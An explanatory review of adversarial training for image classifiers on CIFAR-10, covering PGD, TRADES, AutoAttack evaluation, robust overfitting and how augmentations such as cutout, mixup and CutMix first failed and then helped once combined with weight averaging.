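# Data augmentation in adversarial training: early failures and later gains with weight averaging

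## What is adversarial training, and what is robust overfitting?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. An attack slightly alters each training photograph in whichever way most raises the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered copy. Data augmentation also alters training images, but at random, by shifting them, covering part of them or blending two together. This gives the classifier more varied examples from a limited set of images.

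Data augmentation usually helps in ordinary training, but it did not help adversarial training in tests that several groups ran in 2020. A year later, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, beat the previous best result by nearly three percentage points. They used the same kind of augmentation and no new photographs, but added a running average of the network's weights. Both results depend on robust overfitting, in which the classifier's resistance to attack keeps improving on the training images late in adversarial training but gets worse on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

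### Adversarial examples and the limit on an attack

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported that a change too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. They started from a correctly classified picture and used optimisation to search for the smallest change that made the network give a label of their choosing. In one set of examples, the network classified every altered picture as an ostrich. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while the optimised changes, many times smaller, reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including networks trained on different images, so the weakness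 was not specific to one training run. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

Adversarial training needs a precise definition of a "small" change to an image. A digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual rule lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, up or down. Software typically rescales brightness to run from 0 to 1, so the limit becomes 8/255, about 3% of the full range. These changes are called "ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255" because the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") norm measures the largest change to any single number. An image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 such numbers, and the attacker may change all of them at once. A less common rule limits the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, often to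 128/255. This lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

Most work on augmentation in adversarial training uses the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. This dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and ship. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

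### The min-max objective and PGD

Ordinary training adjusts a network to lower its average loss, a number that grows as the predictions move away from the correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over all such pairs. The network f has weights θ. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, and S is the set of perturbations that the limit allows. L is the loss, in practice cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and training adjusts θ to minimize the average of that maximum (the outer minimum).

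Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network in reasonable time. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(g) )

The attack starts from a random δ inside S. The gradient g shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step α towards higher loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the limit back to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 levels each under the limit of 8, enough to move a pixel value across most of its permitted range. The model then takes an otherwise normal training step on the resulting image with its original, correct label.

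The training step treats δ as fixed, although the worst δ depends on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, the gradient at the exact worst case still gives a downhill direction for the whole min-max problem if the functions are smooth. Deep networks don't meet that condition, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the main support for this method is experimental. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

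Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Adversarial training also takes longer, because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts. The first is clean error, the share of images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The second is the share it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation could push them across. Lowering one part can raise the other. In their toy example, inputs lie on a line where the correct label flips at regular intervals,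 each as long as the largest perturbation the attacker can make. A perfect classifier has 0% clean error but 100% robust error, because the attacker can always push a point into the neighbouring interval. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its clean and robust errors are both 50%.

Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

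L(f(x; θ), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ) )

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, so the right-hand term penalizes predictions that change under attack. The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. The penalty doesn't use the label y, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images.

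In the main TRADES comparison, with β = 6 and a larger network, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Much of this lead of more than nine points turned out to depend on when training stopped rather than on the algorithm.

### Why PGD and AutoAttack figures do not compare

Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. If the attack fails on an image, a successful perturbation may still exist, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

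Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in plain PGD: its fixed step size, whose best value differs from model to model, and the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw outputs by a large constant can produce the same effect without changing its predictions. Croce and Hein found that dividing a published CIFAR-10 model's outputs by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

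Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the outputs are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. Square Attack uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

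Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten points. The early-stopped CIFAR-10 model of Rice and colleagues fell from 58% to 53.42%, their CIFAR-100 model from 28.1% to 18.95%, and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. One model fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. The gap was only about one point for a network from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), which scored 58.22% under 40-step PGD and 57.20% under AutoAttack. Because the gap varies so much, no standard correction converts PGD figures to AutoAttack figures. A PGD figure from one paper and an AutoAttack figure from another can differ by several points even if the models are equally robust, and the gains studied in work on augmentation are often smaller than that.

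AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank more than 120 defences. The DeepMind team often evaluates with a mixture of AutoAttack components and another strong attack, MultiTargeted. This mixture gave 57.14% on the network just mentioned, so the two protocols are nearly interchangeable.

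### The augmentations

The baseline augmentation on CIFAR-10 is pad and crop, which adds 4 blank pixels to every side of the image to make it 40 by 40, then cuts out a 32 by 32 window at random. Researchers usually also flip half the images left to right. The window has 81 possible positions, so pad and crop with flipping yields at most 162 very similar versions of each photograph.

Cutout blanks out a square of the image and leaves the label unchanged. For CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, chose a 16 by 16 square, which covers at most 256 of the 1,024 pixels, or a quarter of the image. It can cover less because they placed the centre of the square anywhere in the image and let the rest hang over the edge. They found this overhang critical to good performance, and their explanation was that the network needs to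 see some images nearly whole.

Mixup blends two entire images, pixel by pixel, and blends their labels in the same proportion. At a ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, a photo of a dog and a photo of a cat become a double exposure labelled "0.7 dog, 0.3 cat". The trainer draws a new ratio for each blend from a Beta distribution. Its parameter, also written α, controls how even the blends tend to be. A value of 1 makes all ratios equally likely, and larger values make ratios near half and half more likely.

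CutMix mixes labels as mixup does, but instead of blending two images, it replaces a random rectangle of one with the same rectangle from the other and weights the labels by area. If a patch of cat covers 30% of a picture of a dog, the label is again 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, but each pixel comes from only one image. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a patch is roughly 17 or 18 pixels on a side. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) argued in *CutMix* that this avoids both the wasted pixels of cutout and the unnatural look of mixup's blended images.

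Cutout, mixup and CutMix all reduce test error in ordinary training. With a large network on CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues measured a clean test error of 3.85% for the baseline, 3.10% with cutout, 3.09% with mixup and 2.88% with CutMix. These are substantial improvements at such low error rates, so people expected them to carry over to adversarial training, where the attack perturbs the image after it has been augmented.

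### Weight averaging

Training changes the weights θ a little at every step. Weight averaging maintains a second set, θ′, on the side and updates it after each step:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

The decay rate τ is just below 1. Rebuffi and colleagues used 0.999, so each step mixes 0.1% of the current weights into the average and reduces the influence of all earlier weights by 0.1%. After 1,000 steps, those earlier weights have about 37% of their former influence. They used 512 images per step, so 1,000 steps is about ten passes through CIFAR-10, which is roughly how far back the average reaches.

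The averaged weights θ′ don't affect training, which continues with θ, and they replace θ only at evaluation. Storing them takes memory for one more copy of the network. With pad-and-crop augmentation alone, Gowal and colleagues found that averaging added 1.41 points of robust accuracy, slightly more than they gained by switching from plain adversarial training to TRADES.

### The discovery of robust overfitting

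In ordinary deep learning, practitioners train for as long as they can. Large networks often fit their training images perfectly, yet their performance on new images tends to keep improving. Rice and colleagues showed that this pattern does not hold in adversarial training.

They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, 28 layers deep and ten times the basic width. They trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first reduction, robust test error fell sharply to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept falling.

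The same pattern appeared on other datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (the same format as CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes), and ImageNet (a much larger collection of bigger photographs). In the table, "best" means the lowest test error at any point in training, and "final" means the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise (points) | Clean error, best → final checkpoint |
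|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% → 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% → 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% → 50.5% |

On the two CIFAR datasets and SVHN, clean error improved slightly while robust error got worse, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The ImageNet row shows the largest change but is the weakest evidence. For that row, Rice and colleagues started from a released model whose training history they could not fully recover and kept training it at a low learning rate. The results varied widely from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of almost nine points around the final figure, and clean accuracy also fell sharply.

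Robust overfitting occurs in more than one training setup. Under the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, robust error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%, and with TRADES it rose from 45.0% to 50.6%. Because the overfitting seemed to begin when the learning rate first dropped, Rice and colleagues tried more gradual schedules, including linear and cosine decay. These smoothed the error curves but did not stop the overfitting, and each had a worse best checkpoint than the abrupt schedule. On SVHN, where the starting learning rate was lower, overfitting began before the learning rate dropped.

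Robust overfitting is different from catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when the training attack takes only a single step. The network then learns to resist only that weak attack, which can be detected by running PGD on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network resists the training attack on the training images, but this robustness generalises poorly to new images, even against the same attack.

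Larger networks had lower robust error but still overfit. At width 20, the largest that Rice and colleagues could fit on their hardware, the best robust error was 41.8% and the final one 48.8%, compared with 43.2% and 51.4% at width 10. This is odd if overfitting results from too much capacity, since a bigger network and a longer training run both give the model more scope to fit its data, but only the extra training raised robust error. Researchers have since proposed several competing explanations.

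### Early stopping as the baseline

The simplest response is to keep the network from before the decline. Using the test images to choose that point would be mild cheating, because the test set would then influence the model it is used to evaluate. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust error on them throughout training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. On a PreAct ResNet-18, a smaller network than the Wide ResNet, that checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself.

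With only a thousand images, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points for an estimate near 47%. That is precise enough here, because the decline is several points and the chosen checkpoint only has to come from the right stretch of training.

Early stopping also made earlier improvements over plain adversarial training look smaller. The published TRADES result, 43.4% robust error, came from a checkpoint shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. Plain PGD training, stopped at its own best point and tested with the same attack, reached 42.3%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent algorithmic gains over plain adversarial training. This was somewhat overstated, since Gowal and colleagues stopped both methods early, tested them with stronger attacks, and found TRADES ahead by 51.91% to 50.80% in robust accuracy. That lead of about one point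 is still much smaller than the nine points the original comparison had suggested.

A proposed cure for robust overfitting therefore has to produce a better best checkpoint, not just reduce the decline that follows it. Suppose a new technique lowers the Wide ResNet's final robust error from 51.4% to 46%. That is more than five points better than the end of an ordinary run, but nearly three points worse than the early-stopped network at 43.2%, and early stopping requires only held-out images and some extra evaluation. Rebuffi and colleagues applied the same standard in 2021, choosing every checkpoint by 40-step PGD on 1,024 held-out images for both the baseline and the augmented runs.

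## Why did cutout, mixup and learned augmentations fail at first?

In 2019 and 2020, four groups tried cutout, mixup, learned augmentations or similar methods in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Data augmentation seemed likely to prevent robust overfitting, because a network should find it harder to memorise images that change every time it sees them. Cutout and mixup made the decline in robust accuracy late in training much smaller, but they barely improved the best checkpoint, and early stopping already avoided the decline without them. Most ready-made combinations of augmentations did slightly worse than pad and crop.

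### Cutout and mixup at different strengths

Rice and colleagues ran the widest search. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and repeated the run with weaker and stronger versions of each augmentation. For cutout, the side of the blanked square ranged from 2 to 20 pixels, so the square covered between 0.4% and 39% of the image. For mixup, α ranged from 0.2 to 2.0. At 0.2, about two-thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image, so most still look like ordinary photographs. At 2.0, only about 6% are that close to a single image.

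Cutout worked best at 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, and mixup at α = 1.4.

| Method | Final robust error | Best robust error | Final clean error | Clean error at best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, pad and crop only | 46.9% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Cutout, 14 pixels | 48.8% | 46.7% | 16.8% | 16.4% |
| Mixup, α = 1.4 | 49.1% | 46.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |

"Final" is the five-epoch average, as before, except in the early-stopping row, where it means the checkpoint that did best on the held-out images.

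By the end of training, cutout was 1.9 points worse than early stopping and mixup 2.2 points worse. When each augmented run was stopped at its best point, cutout matched the baseline and mixup beat it by 0.4 points. That lead is 40 of the 10,000 test images, apparently from a single run, so it could easily be chance. Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tried, only extra images from outside CIFAR-10 clearly beat early stopping.

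"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" concluded that each setting of cutout and mixup was either too weak to prevent robust overfitting or so strong that it over-regularised the network, constraining it so heavily that it fit even its training images poorly. The clearest example of over-regularising came from another remedy in the paper, a penalty on large weights. A strong enough penalty eliminated the overfitting, so that the robust error curves for training and test images coincided, but the network settled at a worse robust test error.

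This account fits cutout better than mixup. With cutout, robust test error rose gradually late in training at every patch length, though less with longer patches. With mixup, the error fluctuated from epoch to epoch but trended downwards, so mixup at least partly stopped the overfitting. Some of mixup's 2.8-point gap between best and final error is probably noise, because the lowest point of a fluctuating curve is below its average even when the curve isn't rising. The main hint of over-regularisation is mixup's clean error, which averaged 23.3% at the end of training, about five points above the early-stopped network's.

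Rice and colleagues also seem to have picked the two strengths by their robust error at the end of training, so the table may leave out a strength that reached a slightly lower error during training but ended with a higher one.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) repeated the test at the same two strengths in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They used the same type of network and a 20-step PGD attack, and ran each method five times. They let the plain network train to the end, so their results show how much of the late decline each augmentation prevented. The table shows their accuracies converted to errors.

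| Limit | Augmentation | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Pad and crop only | 47.2% | 55.6% | 8.4 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Cutout | 47.2% | 49.6% | 2.4 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Mixup | 47.1% | 50.2% | 3.1 |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | Pad and crop only | 30.9% | 34.1% | 3.2 |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | Cutout | 30.6% | 32.3% | 1.7 |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | Mixup | 29.9% | 31.8% | 1.9 |

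Under the ℓ∞ limit, cutout prevented about 70% of the late decline in robustness and mixup about 60%. Their final networks were five to six points more robust than the one trained without either. But the best checkpoints from each of the three runs were within 0.1 points of each other, and mixup's 0.4-point lead in the earlier experiment had nearly disappeared.

The ℓ2 results are a partial exception. Mixup's best checkpoint beat the plain one by about a point, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between mixup runs. That looks like a real gain in peak robustness, at least against PGD.

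The two groups disagree about how cutout affects clean accuracy. At the best ℓ∞ checkpoint, Wu and colleagues measured a clean error of 14.4% for plain training, 19.0% with cutout and 21.2% with mixup. Cutout therefore raised clean error by more than four points in their study, while Rice and colleagues had found that it lowered clean error by nearly two points. Mixup raised clean error in both studies.

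Wu and colleagues' own method, adversarial weight perturbation, reached a better peak than cutout or mixup alone, using the same network and the same 50,000 images. Before each update, the method moves the network's weights a small distance in the direction that most raises the loss. It computes the gradient at that point, then applies the update to the original weights. This favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The best robust error fell to 44.6%, and the final error was only 0.7 points higher.

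### AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix

Cutout and mixup each make one kind of change, while other augmentations combine many, such as rotating the image, shearing it or changing its colours. AutoAugment uses an automated search to choose which operations to apply, how often and how strongly, to raise accuracy in ordinary training. RandAugment drops most of the search and picks operations at random from a fixed list. AugMix applies several random chains of operations to an image and blends the results.

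Gowal and colleagues tested all three on a 28-layer Wide ResNet. They stopped every run early and measured robust accuracy with their mixture of AutoAttack components and MultiTargeted. They trained ten baseline networks, which averaged 50.80% with a spread of 0.23 points. For each alternative, they trained two networks and reported the one with higher robust accuracy on held-out images.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
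|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop with flips (baseline) | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| AutoAugment | 86.24% | 50.37% |
| RandAugment | 85.01% | 47.37% |
| AugMix | 82.05% | 50.12% |
| Baseline + random greyscale only | 84.29% | 51.49% |
| Baseline + greyscale, colour jitter 0.1 | 84.19% | 50.87% |
| Baseline + greyscale, colour jitter 0.2 | 83.80% | 51.10% |
| Baseline + greyscale, colour jitter 0.3 | 82.87% | 50.89% |
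| Baseline + greyscale, colour jitter 0.4 | 83.42% | 50.01% |
| Baseline + greyscale, colour jitter 0.5 | 83.43% | 49.51% |

RandAugment did clearly worse than the baseline, losing 3.4 points. AutoAugment and AugMix lost 0.4 and 0.7 points, small enough losses that a few more runs might change them noticeably. AutoAugment did raise clean accuracy, which its designers had optimised it for, by more than a point. All three policies fell further behind when Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 outside images to the training set, by 1.8 points for AutoAugment and AugMix and 5.9 for RandAugment.

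These results are weak evidence of how well the policies could do after tuning. Gowal and colleagues ran all three at their default settings and noted that other researchers had tuned them mainly for ImageNet. They expected the policies to need more tuning to compete with simple random shifts. Nobody had chosen the defaults for robustness to attacks, either. An adversarially trained network already has to cope with perturbed images, so it may tolerate less additional distortion than an ordinary one.

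The colour experiments show how much an augmentation's strength can matter. Gowal and colleagues took their colour augmentations from SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images. Colour jitter randomly changes properties such as brightness and contrast, and the scheme also turns each image grey with a probability of 20%, whatever the jitter strength. Greyscale alone gained 0.69 points, about three times the spread of the baseline runs. Raising the jitter strength to 0.5 turned this into a loss of 1.29 points, so testing only at that strength would have produced another failed augmentation.

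Greyscale was the one clear success in the table, though its gain was modest. The gain may be exaggerated because greyscale was the best of nine alternatives, but it also came out ahead by 0.29 points with the outside images.

### What early stopping hides

Early stopping affects what we can learn from these comparisons. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested cutout and AutoAugment a year before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting. They were mainly interested in outside images and wanted to know whether stronger augmentation of CIFAR-10 could provide a similar benefit. They trained a Wide ResNet of the same size with the TRADES loss and did not stop these runs early.

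They first checked that AutoAugment and cutout reproduced the published clean accuracies in ordinary training, so a coding mistake is an unlikely explanation for the adversarial training results. Under a 40-step PGD attack with five restarts, robust accuracy after adversarial training was 47.5% for the baseline, 47.4% with AutoAugment and 51.2% with cutout. Cutout also reduced the late decline in the training curves, while AutoAugment left it unchanged.

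A gain of 3.7 points is larger than most improvements in this field, but Carmon and colleagues reasonably described the benefit of both augmentations as essentially nil, because cutout had recovered only part of what early stopping recovers. The published TRADES network, which came from a checkpoint before the decline, scored 55.4% under the same attack. Their own early-stopped attempt to reproduce it, on a slightly smaller network, scored 54.1%.

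The size of cutout's gain is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Carmon and colleagues report 50.8% for a baseline with what appear to be the same settings, which would shrink the gain to 0.4 points. In Wu and colleagues' five-run averages, which are firmer evidence, cutout improved the final network by about six points.

The same augmentation can appear to add six points or nothing, depending on which checkpoint the researcher measures. Early stopping removes the late decline from the baseline, so an augmentation that mainly prevents that decline adds little.

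The timing of the best checkpoint probably explains much of this. In a plain run that Wu and colleagues examined, robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103 of 200, just after the first drop in the learning rate. Until then, robust accuracy had stayed fairly close on training and test images. By epoch 200, it was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. Augmentation is supposed to narrow this gap, so it has far more to correct in the later epochs, but a comparison that uses the checkpoint from epoch 103 leaves those epochs out.

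Another experiment by Carmon and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained networks on images with heavy random noise instead of an attack, a method that did not overfit in their tests. Adding cutout or AutoAugment made no visible difference. They used only 1,000 test images, so they could have missed a small effect, but the result is what we would expect if these augmentations help mainly by limiting overfitting.

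Comparing best checkpoints is still the right test for a practical choice, but it doesn't distinguish an augmentation that prevents most of the decline in robustness from one that has no effect. That difference matters to researchers looking for methods to combine, because a network that can train for another hundred epochs without losing much robustness might benefit from some other change that would not help a network already in decline.

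### One change at a time

Weight averaging was a candidate for that other change, and Gowal and colleagues tested it in the same 2020 paper as AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix. A decay rate of 0.999 raised robust accuracy with pad and crop to 52.21%, the gain of 1.41 points mentioned earlier. A rate of 0.9975 was slightly better, at 52.31%. Short averages did not help. At a rate of 0.95, where the average covers only the most recent updates, robust accuracy was 50.46%, slightly below the baseline.

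They also noticed that the averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs. Without averaging, the peak was brief and easy to miss. So averaging affected the later part of training, which is also when cutout and mixup had their largest effect in other groups' experiments.

Gowal and colleagues never combined weight averaging with new augmentations. They described their tests as independent experiments, each of which changed only one part of the baseline. They did not test cutout or mixup, citing the negative results of Rice and colleagues, and tried other augmentations instead.

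This design can miss an important effect. The gain from making two changes together has three parts:

gain from both = gain from augmentation alone + gain from averaging alone + interaction

The interaction is the gain from both changes together minus the sum of their separate gains. It can be positive or negative, and measuring it takes a run with both changes. Suppose cutout alone adds nothing to the best checkpoint and averaging alone adds 1.41 points. If the interaction is zero, the two together also add 1.41 points, and there is no reason to use cutout. If the interaction is two points, they add 3.41, but the separate experiments give the same results in both cases.

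The final recipe in the 2020 paper combined changes that had each helped on their own: TRADES, weight averaging, a larger network and a different activation function (the simple formula that each unit applies to its input). It listed no new augmentation. Cutout and mixup had not helped on their own under the ℓ∞ limit, and the recipe also omitted the greyscale step, which had gained 0.69 points.

Researchers usually test changes separately and combine the ones that help, because testing every combination takes too much compute. With ten possible changes, testing each one separately takes eleven settings, including the baseline, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks, and one network of the baseline size took about an hour and a half on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips. Testing changes separately works well as long as their effects roughly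 add up.

Carmon et al., Rice et al. and Wu et al. did not add weight averaging to their augmented runs either. Their results are good evidence that cutout and mixup, used alone under the ℓ∞ limit, did not beat early stopping, but they don't show how the same augmentations perform with averaging. Rebuffi et al., again including Gowal, tested that combination in 2021.

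## What changed when augmentation was combined with weight averaging?

Averaging a Wide ResNet's weights raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five points with CutMix, but by less than a point with pad and crop. The averaged CutMix network was three points more robust than the averaged pad-and-crop one. Rebuffi and colleagues found no such advantage for CutMix without averaging. Anyone who had tested CutMix only without averaging would probably have dropped it, as other groups dropped cutout and mixup in 2020.

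### A clue from training with extra images

The idea of combining augmentation with weight averaging came from a setting without robust overfitting. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images to CIFAR-10, robust accuracy no longer fell after the learning rate dropped. Weight averaging still made the network more robust, which suggests that it does more than counter overfitting.

Without the outside images, averaging helped, but the averaged network still overfit and lost robustness after the learning rate dropped. At τ = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 or so training steps. The learning rate dropped around step 26,000 of about 39,000. By the end of the run, weights from before the drop made up only about two millionths of the average, so almost all of it came from the period of overfitting.

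Rebuffi and colleagues therefore proposed that weight averaging improves robustness more when successive versions of the network stay about equally robust. They thought of the average as an ensemble, a group of networks that predict better together than separately, and an ensemble suffers if some members are much worse than others.

If this is right, an augmentation can be valuable even if it only prevents the late decline in robustness, which early stopping also avoids. When robustness holds up, averaging can combine weights from a long stretch of training, whereas early stopping selects a single set.

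### The first test with mixup

Mixup was a good test because, without averaging, it kept robust accuracy level after the learning rate dropped, but its best checkpoint was clearly less robust than the best one with pad and crop.

With weight averaging, mixup overtook pad-and-crop. The averaged pad-and-crop network slowly lost robustness after the learning rate dropped. The averaged mixup network dipped briefly in robustness because the average then combined very different weights, but it improved from there until the end of training. Mixup's lead can't be due to better individual networks, since those were worse than pad-and-crop's.

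Rebuffi and colleagues then tried cutout and CutMix. Without averaging, the best checkpoint from each was about as robust under 40-step PGD as the best pad-and-crop checkpoint. Afterward, robust accuracy fell with cutout but stayed level with CutMix. The hypothesis therefore predicted that averaging would help CutMix more than cutout, and it did.

The sizes of the gains mostly fit as well, since mixup and CutMix, which kept robust accuracy steady, gained more than cutout and pad-and-crop, which did not. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported gains from averaging of up to 5.79 points with mixup, 3.14 with CutMix using fixed-size patches, and 2.05 with cutout. The final paper gives a gain of 0.78 with pad-and-crop.

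One result doesn't fit well with the idea that averaging helps more when robust accuracy stays steady during training. When the team trained the same network with no augmentation, not even pad and crop, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%. That gain of 7.47 points is the largest of all, even though a network that sees exactly the same images in every epoch should overfit especially badly. The final paper gives the two figures in a caption and doesn't discuss them. Perhaps averaging also repairs some of the damage in a poorly trained network, in which case its benefit depends on more than steady robust accuracy.

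### The training recipe

Most of the experiments used a 28-layer Wide ResNet called WRN-28-10, which has 36 million weights. Each training step with CutMix worked as follows:

1. Take 512 training images and paste a square patch from another image into each. The share of the image that the patch is meant to cover is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, though part of the patch may hang over the edge. This gives an augmented image x′ and a mixed label y′.
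2. Attack x′ for ten steps under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 to find a perturbation δ.
3. Compute the TRADES loss on the augmented image and update the weights θ.
4. Mix the new weights into the running average, with τ = 0.999.

The loss in step 3 is the ordinary TRADES loss with x′ and y′ in place of the original image and label:

L(f(x′; θ), y′) + β · KL( f(x′ + δ; θ), f(x′; θ) )

If y′ is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, the left-hand term is 0.7 times the loss for "dog" plus 0.3 times the loss for "cat".

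The paper's description of the attack is not quite consistent. In the main text, the attack pushes the prediction away from the network's own prediction on x′, as in standard TRADES, but in an appendix formula it pushes away from the mixed label y′. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code to see which was used.

Rebuffi and colleagues tried augmenting images before and after attacking them, and found that augmenting first worked significantly better. An attack computes its perturbation for the whole image, so pasting in a patch afterwards destroys part of the perturbation, and the rest may no longer fool the network. The network would then train against a weaker attack than the one used in testing.

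Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs and, two-thirds of the way through, cut the learning rate tenfold. One run took about two and a half hours on 32 TPU cores. For the attack, they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, but they saw no significant difference when they used standard PGD.

For each setting, the researchers trained two networks, kept each run's best checkpoint as measured on the 1,024 held-out images, and then chose the better of the two on the same images. The final test used the mixture of AutoAttack components and MultiTargeted. The pad-and-crop baseline had the same loss, number of epochs and selection procedure as CutMix, so the extra training and the switch to TRADES can't explain CutMix's lead over it.

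### The two-by-two comparison

The main result comes from four settings of the WRN-28-10, with and without CutMix and with and without averaging.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without averaging | Robust accuracy with averaging | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5.0 |

Rebuffi and colleagues don't report a score for CutMix without weight averaging, but another of their experiments implies one. They trained two CutMix networks separately and averaged their predictions. The pair scored 56.35%, a reported 3.82 points more than a single network, so a single network must have scored 52.53%. Three snapshots from one run without weight averaging had similar scores of 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%.

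These figures give the interaction between the two changes:

- CutMix alone: 52.53 − 53.66 = −1.13
- Averaging alone: 54.44 − 53.66 = 0.78
- Both together: 57.50 − 53.66 = 3.84
- Interaction: 3.84 − (−1.13) − 0.78 = 4.19

The interaction is larger than the total gain because it also makes up for what CutMix loses on its own. If the two effects had just added up, the network with both changes would have scored 53.31%, slightly worse than the network with neither.

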